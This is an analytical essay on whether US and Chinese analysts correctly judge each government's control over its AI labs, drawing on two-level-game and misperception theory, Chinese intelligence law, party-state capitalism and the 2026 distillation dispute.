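# How US and Chinese analysts judge each other's control over domestic AI firms

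## What it means for a government to control its AI firms

Companies in the United States and China develop most of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, and analysts in each country have views on how far the other country's government controls its companies. Many Americans describe Chinese AI companies as arms of the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads. Chinese commentators describe American companies both as profit-seeking businesses beyond anyone's control and as instruments of Washington, which are hard to reconcile. These beliefs matter if Washington or Beijing promises that its AI industry will hold back, for instance by delaying a dangerous model, because the other government must then judge whether the companies will comply.

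Few companies are at issue. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three established American frontier labs, or developers of the most capable models. Meta and xAI compete with them. The Chinese field is more dispersed and includes younger companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, as well as large internet groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. In the US government, the Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, and the Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces. In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs much of industrial policy, a committee known as TC260 writes security standards, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI for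 the military.

### Ownership, law, leverage and obedience

The word "control" can refer to several relations between a government and a company, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Ownership, meaning who holds the shares and the votes, is the easiest to observe. Legal authority is what statutes and regulations allow an agency to order or forbid. Informal leverage comes from an official's ability to grant or withhold something the company wants, such as a contract, a licence or a quick answer from a regulator. Obedience is whether the company complies when an official asks it to do something it would rather not do.

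State ownership and strict laws do not guarantee that a company will obey the government. Managers at a company owned outright by a ministry may still ignore its instructions because they know the business and the ministry does not. A company with no state shareholders may act on an official's hint because it needs that official's approval for something else next month. A strict law does little if the agency in charge cannot find out whether companies complied.

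Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis on American export controls, defines relations between state and business by subordination, the degree to which private interests give way to state objectives. By this definition, even a private company can be highly subordinate to the state. Kot writes that the Chinese state uses formal and informal methods to promote, supervise and direct capital, including private capital. The thesis treats the mingling of civilian and military industry separately, and argues that both this mingling and state-business relations affect distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use of a technology. Kot also acknowledges that studying one country risks a false dichotomy between a free-market America and a state-capitalist China. This caution is fair, because a government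 that licenses exports and buys software for its army also has leverage over companies, whatever its economic doctrine.

A government's promise of restraint depends on whether its companies obey it, but obedience is the hardest of these relations to observe. A company that does what officials want may be obeying them, or it may have wanted the same thing all along. If nobody can find an order, officials may never have given one, or managers may have anticipated it and acted first. A government's legal powers, its record of getting companies to give way, and what analysts in the rival capital believe it can do are therefore three separate things. The analysts' beliefs may rest on very little evidence.

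### The power to restrain and the power to direct

Governments want two kinds of power over companies. The power to restrain is the ability to make a firm stop, delay or limit something it wants to do. The power to direct is the ability to make a firm work for state ends, such as military or intelligence tasks.

A government can have the power to restrain its firms without the power to compel them to work for it. Kot's thesis opens with the US government's decision on October 7, 2022 to sharply restrict American companies' exports of advanced computing and chip-making items to China. The rule stopped chip designers from making sales they wanted to make, but it gave the Commerce Department no authority to set their engineers to work on missile guidance. For that, the government would need a contract the company was willing to sign, or some other statute. The reverse could also happen. A state's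 intelligence service might be able to compel a lab to hand over a model, while no agency had the authority to forbid the lab to publish it.

A government's power to make AI firms build something and its power to make them hold back often rest on the same leverage, since an official who can close a company down can use that threat for either purpose. But the two powers call for different evidence. If a lab works for the army, the government may be able to direct it, or may only have found a willing contractor. Either way, this doesn't show whether the government could make the lab abandon a training run. A government also needs only one capable company to get a military system built, but to keep a promise that its industry will hold back, it needs every company to comply, including those that have no business with the state and nothing to lose by displeasing it.

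### Promises that a government cannot keep

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at Level I, and each side's domestic constituents must accept the result at Level II. Putnam calls the set of all agreements that a side's constituents would accept its "win-set". An agreement between the US and China can hold only if it lies in both countries' win-sets, and the smaller those sets are, the less likely they are to overlap.

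Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a government reneges because it benefits from doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In involuntary defection, it wants to keep its word but cannot, because the agreement fails at home. One of Putnam's examples is close to the AI question because it concerned what an industry would do. In a dispute over textiles, Japanese Prime Minister Sato made President Nixon a promise that he could not keep.

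Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic process, formal or informal, that is needed to endorse or implement an agreement. If a debtor government agrees on austerity with the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions then withhold the cooperation that the programme needs, ratification has failed, even though no one has voted. An AI company that kept training a model after its government had promised a halt would be in the same position as those unions. The problem is not limited to democracies. The Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930, under the prevailing interpretation of the constitution. A one-party state can also fail to deliver on an agreement if the people whose cooperation it needs are strong enough to refuse.

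Putnam adds in a footnote that the argument assumes negotiators are uncertain about what their constituents will accept. If they knew exactly, they would never propose an agreement that was bound to fail. Involuntary defection thus begins with a misjudgement, which may be a government's misjudgement of its own companies.

A government that cheats also has every reason to claim that it was unable to comply, which makes its explanation hard for the other side to trust. Putnam thinks that reputation limits this kind of misrepresentation, but he leaves open the empirical question of how far reputations carry over from negotiators to the groups behind them. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the American delegation argued both that domestic politics narrowly limited what President Carter could promise on energy and that he could deliver what he did promise. A government that makes promises about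 its AI companies has to convince its partner of both claims too, and the first tends to weaken the second.

How an analyst explains a breach of an AI agreement depends on how much control they think the government has over its firms. Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model beyond an agreed limit. An American analyst who considers the lab a state agent, a firm that acts on a government's instructions whoever owns it, will conclude that Beijing cheated. That analyst has ruled out involuntary defection, in which a government means to comply but fails to make its firms do so, before looking at the case. An analyst who thinks Beijing's control is loose can consider either explanation. The same applies when a Chinese analyst judges an American lab.

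### Why a rival looks more united than it is

Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) gives some reason to expect analysts to lean towards that assumption. Its ninth hypothesis is that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is", and to underestimate how much of a rival's policy comes from internal bargaining, misunderstandings, or subordinates who ignore their instructions.

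Jervis gives two main reasons why people see another state's actions as more planned than they are. People try to fit too many complicated events into one pattern, and are slow to admit that some incidents have nothing to do with their theory. They are also unfamiliar with how the other state makes its decisions. They see only the resulting actions, so they find it simplest to explain them with a rational plan, even when they know that no such plan could explain their own government's conduct. In the late 1880s, when the US and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, agents of both countries on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's actions were official policy, and each grew more suspicious.

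People also make this error about rivals that are not dictatorships. Jervis notes that managers and unions in labour disputes may each wrongly believe that headquarters controls the other side, and that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to see the other party as more disciplined. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis's 1976 book, repeats and extends the claim. According to Yuqi's (2021) reading notes, the book holds that states outside an alliance overestimate its unity more than its members do, that hostile blocs overestimate each other's cohesion, and that the mistake can make interests look incompatible when they are not.

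The 1968 article supports the hypothesis with historical examples, but it does not count the cases in which observers judged a rival's unity correctly or missed a plan that did exist. The hypothesis also concerns governments and their agents, and private companies are a step further from government than those agents. Most importantly, a general tendency to overestimate rivals' centralization does not establish how centralized a particular rival is, since some rivals are centralized.

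Jervis's next hypothesis comes nearest to explaining when an analyst can soundly infer central direction from what a rival's company does. It concerns the habit of taking a foreign ministry's position for that of its whole government. Jervis grants that this is often accurate, but it fails when the government is divided or the ministry acts without authorization. In 1918 the Allies misjudged Japanese intentions in Siberia partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to a minority. By the same reasoning, an analyst may read a company's conduct as state policy if there is separate evidence that officials authorized it and no sign that other parts of the government were working against it.

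Jervis's last hypothesis supplies a stricter test, under which evidence helps in choosing between two theories only if one of them cannot explain it. When German ships moved towards Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians took the course as proof that the fleet meant to break out into the Atlantic, but it was equally consistent with an invasion. A Chinese lab's decision to give its model away free is similarly ambiguous, since both a state plan and an ordinary bid for market share would explain it. If the lab instead cancelled a profitable launch the day after regulators summoned its managers, commercial motives would explain far less, and it would be reasonable to infer government control.

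An analyst who knows about the bias may still decide to keep it. Jervis makes this point about the related tendency to see other states as more hostile than they are. Needless suspicion can set off a cycle of arms and tension, but trusting a hostile state is also dangerous. If the first risk seems smaller, given how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do, suspicion is the safer mistake. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is not evidence of how the rival's industry works.

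### Who the analysts are and what their words can prove

"Analysts" here means officials, legislators, scholars, think-tank researchers, writers for state media, and companies with a commercial stake in the answer. They write for different readers and face different risks if they are wrong.

Officials may see intelligence that nobody else sees, but they can still misjudge it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found overconfidence among them and showed that two minutes of training reduced it significantly. Professional habit also affects judgement. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, though the experiment could not show whether they saw more accurately. People whose job is to find state influence over foreign companies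 may likewise see more of it than others do, rightly or wrongly. Legislators also speak to voters, so a speech at a hearing is better evidence of what a politician thinks will be popular than of what he or she has concluded.

Chinese state media answer to the party, so their editorials are strong evidence of what the party-state wants readers at home or abroad to hear, but weak evidence of what officials tell each other in private. A scholar's article is better evidence of its author's actual reasoning, though censors, employers and funders can all limit what the author will publish. Such an article can show that an argument circulates among people who advise the government, but not that any minister accepts it.

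Lobbying letters from AI labs need the most careful reading. An American lab that tells Washington its Chinese competitors take orders from Beijing may hope for lighter rules, public money or restrictions on those competitors. Its claims may be true, but they need support from a source that does not stand to gain. The letter does show which argument the company expects to persuade officials and, indirectly, what the company thinks they already believe.

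Researchers who compare the two countries have chosen different kinds of sources. Siddiqui and colleagues analysed 44 primary documents in the original languages, including corporate papers. They accepted that corporate papers do not fully represent national policy, but reasoned that companies shape policy through standards bodies, testimony and the movement of staff into and out of government. They left out think-tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know how each country states its priorities to its own public. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and leading experts, favouring people likely to advise policymakers. They looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection can show that such concern exists in both countries but not how common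 it is. They also point out that it provides no evidence about private discussions.

The chip controls of 2022 cost American companies sales, which suggests that the officials behind them took the danger seriously, since a policy that causes losses is harder to fake than a statement. It is less clear which danger they had in mind. Officials spoke of the PLA's use of supercomputers in weapons design and denied any wish to hold back China's economy, while some outside observers thought that was the aim. Kot argues that American perceptions of Chinese companies' ties to the state and the army helped move Washington from targeted controls towards country-wide ones. If so, those perceptions affected Chinese companies whether or not they were accurate about each company.

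## The American case that Chinese labs act for the state

Americans who regard Chinese AI labs as arms of the party-state argue that a Chinese company cannot refuse the party, so private ownership is very weak evidence of whom the company serves. They seldom claim that officials run the labs from day to day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the argument in September 2025, when it stopped serving businesses majority-owned by companies from China and other countries where it does not sell. It said that Chinese law can force such businesses to share data and work with intelligence services, and that they would struggle to resist wherever they operated and whatever their staff preferred.

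In Congress, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party holds this view most strongly. In April 2025 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, published a report whose title called DeepSeek the party's "latest tool". Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gave the committee a more careful version in April 2026, in which the companies have their own motives and the party backs them. He described Chinese AI companies as drawn by the promise of fortune and "emboldened by a Chinese Communist Party desperate to usurp American leadership". OpenAI had gone further in a March 2025 submission to the White House, calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warning that the party could compel it to tamper with its models.

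The Department of Homeland Security warned American businesses in December 2020 that Chinese law can require Chinese firms to hand over data, and Christopher Wray made similar arguments as FBI director. Congress acted on this reasoning in 2024, when it ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app or lose the American market.

### What Chinese law requires

The legal argument usually starts with Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to "request" or "demand" that help; the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, also requires network operators to give technical assistance to the police and state security organs,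 and the 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when those organs need data for national security or a criminal investigation. The secrecy duty in Article 7 is important to the American case because a company that had received an order could not lawfully admit it, which makes its denials weak evidence.

Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches. In 2018 two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law does not let the authorities order a manufacturer to plant backdoors in its equipment. Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, submitted their declaration to American regulators. The law's wording gives a narrow reading some support. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organizations. The law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, with penalties that include up to 15 days' detention, but it sets no specific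 penalty for a company that merely declines to help. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that the government had not asked companies to spy and would not do so.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, responded to the Huawei declaration in 2019, objecting mainly that a statute's wording matters little if the authorities can exceed it without consequence. This is a better argument than the one from Article 7, but it also makes Article 7 less important. If officials can compel a company regardless of the statute, they could do so before 2017 too, and Article 7 mainly shows what they expect of companies.

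The case therefore depends on whether a court could protect a company that refused. A Chinese company can sue a government agency under the Administrative Litigation Law, but not over acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. The party also leads the judiciary, and in 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. A Chinese lab seems very unlikely to challenge the Ministry of State Security as Apple challenged the FBI in 2016, when it openly refused to help unlock a terrorist's iPhone and fought the order in court until the FBI dropped it.

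Even so, Article 7 is too narrow to support the wider claim about Chinese labs. A demand for a lab's user records, or perhaps for the model itself, could count as a request for help with intelligence work, but an instruction to stop training a dangerous model would not. The article is evidence that Beijing can direct companies, but showing that it can also restrain them would require other evidence.

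### Party organizations and "CCP Inc."

Chinese company law provides for party organizations inside companies, including private ones, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three full members work. Their formal powers vary with ownership. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the constitution directs the party organization to carry out party policy and to guide and supervise the company's compliance with the law, but gives it no authority over business decisions.

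A party branch at an AI lab shows that the party has members there. They may report on the managers or pass messages to them, and a chief executive who belongs to the party personally owes it obedience. But the branch's existence doesn't show whether it can overrule the managers.

Jude Blanchette, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2020 essay, *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."*. "China Inc." was the older picture of a national economy that the state coordinated like a single business. Blanchette argued that under Xi Jinping the party had moved to the centre of a system that mixes state and private firms, and that it works through investment funds, party organizations and political pressure as well as ownership. If so, outsiders can no longer tell which companies serve the party's aims by whether their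 capital is public or private. The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai describe a similar system as "party-state capitalism", in which the party puts its own political survival ahead of growth and expects loyalty from private business.

The case of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, fits this description. In November 2020 regulators halted its share sale, worth more than $30 billion, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after Ma had criticized them in public. Ant accepted the decision. This is strong evidence that Beijing can restrain a very large private company at great cost to its owners. But regulators had to stop Ant because it was following its own plans, so the case also counts against the idea that Ant had been a state agent all along. Blanchette's thesis describes the system in which Chinese companies operate, but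 it can't show who made a particular decision inside one of them.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of linking civilian and military industry so that each can use the other's technology. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became chair of a new party commission to oversee it. In 2020 the State Department described the policy's aim as removing the barriers between China's commercial research and its defence industry. Congress required the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies", a legal category that includes contributors to military-civil fusion. The Pentagon added Tencent to the list in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake.

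A model that writes software for a bank can also write software for a radar station, so the PLA may gain from any capable Chinese lab, whether or not the lab wants to help. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai objected that American officials had treated China's ambition to use private companies for military work as already achieved, when those companies still faced real obstacles to doing it.

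Military use of a model is also weak evidence of who controls the company that made it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. A user linked to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to develop about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences, with a default scenario that at one point contained 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer, drafted a specification for an anti-torpedo system. Nobody would infer from these cases that Anthropic works for the PLA, and Chinese officers' use of a Chinese model, especially one that anybody can download, does not by itself show that the lab behind it does. That conclusion needs further evidence, such as a contract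 or signs that the lab adapted the model for them.

### The distillation dispute

The laws and institutions described so far show what the party-state might do with a lab. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones.

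On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic wrote that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

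The White House took up the accusation in April in a memo, quoted by PC Gamer, that blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China". That phrase leaves open whether the entities answer to the Chinese government, but the headline of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) named China itself as the accused. The Chinese Embassy called the claim "pure slander". TechRadar reported that the State Department also sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable named the same three labs as Anthropic had.

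According to Lawfare, Anthropic then told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, and that the campaign would help the PLA. Anthropic expanded its accusations in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), it accused seven China-based labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and another 23 million to Moonshot.

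On September 8, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and advised American labs to share intelligence and subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers.

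China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but it also offered talks. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry also complained that American security agencies were intervening in ordinary business on behalf of private interests. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress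 to technological self-reliance.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Moonshot has told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from a new architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

### Direction, encouragement or tolerance

The evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models is fairly good. Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing them and has not released the account records behind its accusation, but its claims are specific, and some Chinese researchers have openly described similar work. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one paper from April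 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. Such papers do not confirm the fraudulent accounts or the volumes that Anthropic alleges.

The advisory claims much less about the state's role than its tone suggests. The NSA, CISA and FBI attribute the campaigns to companies, which they write in the summary acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The section on attribution repeats this in similar words. Neither section alleges that an official ordered, funded or coordinated anything, and neither gives evidence that the government knew. In American intelligence writing, "likely" usually means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. The agencies do write that the Chinese AI "sector" has turned to a "comprehensive distillation strategy", which makes six competing companies sound like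 one actor. They infer the importance of distillation from its scale and sophistication. Scale may show how much the companies relied on distillation, but it doesn't show who decided that they should.

Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, although the agencies date R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still fall outside the period the agencies give. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI gives away for others to build on, among Moonshot's sources. These slips don't refute the general charge, but they make it harder to accept the agencies' unsupported judgement about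 what the Chinese government knew.

The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, for example in a package of manufacturing policies that eight agencies published in January 2026, but they do not instruct companies to distil American models. Such promotion is steering, in which a government influences companies through guidance and support rather than commands. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection of their outputs begins. Companies carrying out a state programme would have had less need to ask. But the question suggests that they thought the ministry could draw a line and that crossing it might have consequences for them.

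Much of the conduct that Anthropic describes looks commercial. According to Infobae, Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. A company might do this to keep customers who would find its own model disappointing. An intelligence service would have good reason to forbid it, because it gives the customers' requests to an American company. American developers have distilled their competitors' models too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train models.

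One of Anthropic's findings shows the party-state's influence on what a lab wanted from Claude. DeepSeek's accounts asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably needed these to train its own models to avoid such topics. Chinese rules require AI services to respect political limits, so a purely commercial company selling to the public in China would also have to comply.

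The claim that Beijing tolerated distillation is much better supported than the claim that it directed it. Three people told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese government therefore knew of Washington's allegations by then at the latest. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

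### From "could be compelled" to "is an agent"

American analysts often argue that Chinese labs are agents of the state because the party-state could compel them to act. If officials demanded help, a lab would probably have to give it, because no court would protect it and its managers would have a great deal to lose. But this doesn't show that officials have made such a demand or that they directed the lab's past decisions. Calling the lab a state agent requires some evidence of instructions, or at least of conduct that its own interests cannot explain.

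For some decisions, it is enough to know that a state could compel a company to act. A hospital choosing where to store patients' records does not need proof that an intelligence service has already read them. The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in January 2025, when it upheld the law against TikTok. It held that even if China had not yet used its relationship with ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, the government could reasonably conclude that it might. This reasoning is sound for judging future risk, but it does not help establish who decided on MiniMax's distillation campaign.

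Defenders of the American view can reply that the state does not need to give orders, because a founder who saw what happened to Jack Ma will work out what the party wants and do it unasked. This is surely true to some extent, but the argument cannot be tested if obedience explains the absence of orders as well as their presence. Distillation cannot settle whether the labs act for the state, because cheap access to American capabilities benefits both the labs and the party.

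### Whether Beijing could stop its labs

If no Chinese company can refuse the party, Beijing can stop its labs whenever it wants, and anything they keep doing is something Beijing has chosen to allow. Much of the public evidence on distillation fits this view. Chinese officials heard the complaint in Chengdu, and two months later the Ministry of Commerce publicly defended the practice. But a government that considers distillation legitimate has little reason to ban it, so we don't yet know whether the labs would obey a ban. The case would be stronger if Beijing explicitly banned distillation and American companies then showed that the traffic had stopped from all the labs they had named, including the smaller ones.

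The record outside AI suggests that Chinese companies sometimes act against official wishes. In June 2021 Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York although regulators had reportedly suggested a delay. Within days the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. Both penalties came after Didi had sold its shares. The difference between preventing an act and punishing it would matter more for AI, because once a lab has published a model for anyone to download, the government cannot recall the copies even if it ruins the lab.

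## Western analysts who see bargaining and steering instead of command

Many Western specialists on China accept that the party-state could break any AI company, but they doubt that it runs the industry by giving orders. They think officials usually get what they want through money, permits and hints, and that companies sometimes get what they want too. Some of these analysts expect a lab to give way as soon as Beijing insists, while others expect it to haggle, wait or take its business to a friendlier city.

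### Steering without seizure

In *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article for the Cairo Review, Paul Triolo (2026), a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks Beijing has not taken over its leading labs because it has no need to. Many people in Washington assume it could do so overnight. Chinese companies must register models that they offer to the public, and officials can open a cybersecurity review, ration computing power or decide what state-owned enterprises buy. With these tools, which Triolo calls "state steering", a government can fit a lab into national plans while the founders keep their shares.

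Seizing a lab could also ruin it, because the best Chinese labs depend on paying customers, contact with researchers abroad, freedom to experiment and engineers who have other options. Triolo argues that a nationalized lab could lose its best people and fall behind even if the state gave it all the computing power it needed. He sees the same concern behind the emphasis in Chinese planning documents on attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also interpret a 2025 law promoting the private sector as a sign that the state is relaxing control, though they add that it is still early. Documents like these are weak evidence, because the party's slogan about supporting both the public and the private economy, which Triolo also cites, was official policy throughout the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020.

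Triolo expects Beijing to consider harder measures if, for example, a lab became strategically indispensable and resisted guidance, a model caused a serious safety or political incident, or a military crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, he expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions before a formal takeover. In his account, the labs are free only as long as Beijing finds their freedom useful. That is closer to the American view of the labs as state agents than the word "steering" suggests, though Triolo still treats the labs' ordinary decisions as their own.

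In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin says competition led Chinese labs to give their models away. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its models. These separate motives make a single state plan less likely, although officials may have encouraged all three companies. Graylin concedes that the state can direct companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and mentions its recent push for leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. He has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so he knows these firms well but also has a professional attachment to trade with them.

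### Cycles of loosening and tightening

In a July 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. The study divides China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods. Officials spent heavily and regulated little until early 2020, then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022. When economic growth had slumped and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 persuaded them that China had fallen behind, they relaxed the rules to help companies catch up. DeepSeek's R1 model restored their confidence in early 2025 and began a fourth period, whose direction Singer and Sheehan thought was still uncertain.

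Their best example of companies changing a rule comes from the third period. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have made developers ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and everything their models produced, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published detailed objections, and large companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of their suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was the second of seven agencies to sign it, and its growing role suggested that economic growth had become a higher priority relative to control. The episode is good evidence that companies with allies inside the government can soften a rule while it is still a draft, but not that they can ignore one already in force.

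The theory of cycles is harder to assess, because policy has changed direction too few times since 2017 to establish a cycle. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, which would make it impossible to tell which drove policy. But by their own account, growth held steady at around 6.5 per cent in the first period, when Beijing regulated lightly because it still saw itself as catching up. If anything, that suggests confidence matters more than growth. If so, Beijing should now be tightening control, since its labs are strong even though its economy is weak.

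### Party-state capitalism

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, who developed an account of party-state capitalism for the Xi era, see a lasting change rather than the cycle Singer and Sheehan describe. They accept that private Chinese firms pursue profit and that founders still run them, but argue that founders can no longer ignore politics.

*China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, their 2022 article in the journal *International Security*, examines the consequences abroad. As the line between party and company blurred, foreign governments became wary of many more Chinese companies. The United States and its allies screened Chinese investment more strictly and restricted companies such as Huawei. Those measures fed Beijing's fear that foreigners meant to contain China. The article describes this as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make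 other states feel less safe.

If they are right, American suspicion of Chinese labs is partly a reasonable response to what the party has done, but it also gives the party a reason to do more of the same. But the article was published just before ChatGPT was released and covers the economy as a whole, so it offers no evidence about any particular AI lab.

### Bargaining with local governments

Two legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, Cheng and Lim, have made the most detailed case for bargaining, so this school is Western only in that it responds to a largely Western literature. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines 15 companies that the Ministry of Science and Technology named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. It draws on company constitutions, procurement contracts, regulations, policy documents, press reports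 and a few interviews. It aims to describe how the state deals with companies as an investor, regulator and customer, and does not measure how often either side got its way.

They found that the state, as an investor, usually holds a small stake or none, and relies on board seats, golden shares (small state shareholdings with special rights, such as a veto) and founders' ties to political bodies. They report state equity inconsistently, counting it in three of the companies in the text but listing it in five in their table.

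Their findings on regulation are more original. Beijing sets the goals, and local governments pay companies to pursue them. Shenzhen, for instance, has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year, or about $69 million, for developing and training AI models. Local officials advance their careers by showing results, so a company that can choose between cities has bargaining power. Some cities also relax enforcement. Wuhan licensed Baidu's driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national legislation on liability for their accidents, and Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024. The delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator approved the service.

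The state can be a strict customer. Under a contract with the railway police, the facial-recognition company Yitu had to hand over its custom-written source code, return the government's data and delete its own copies. Cheng and Lim use such contracts to challenge the common claim that Chinese AI companies thrive on police surveillance data. But the contract shows only what the police demanded, and Yitu may not have complied. Cheng and Lim accept that companies and officials may also have informal arrangements that don't appear in public documents.

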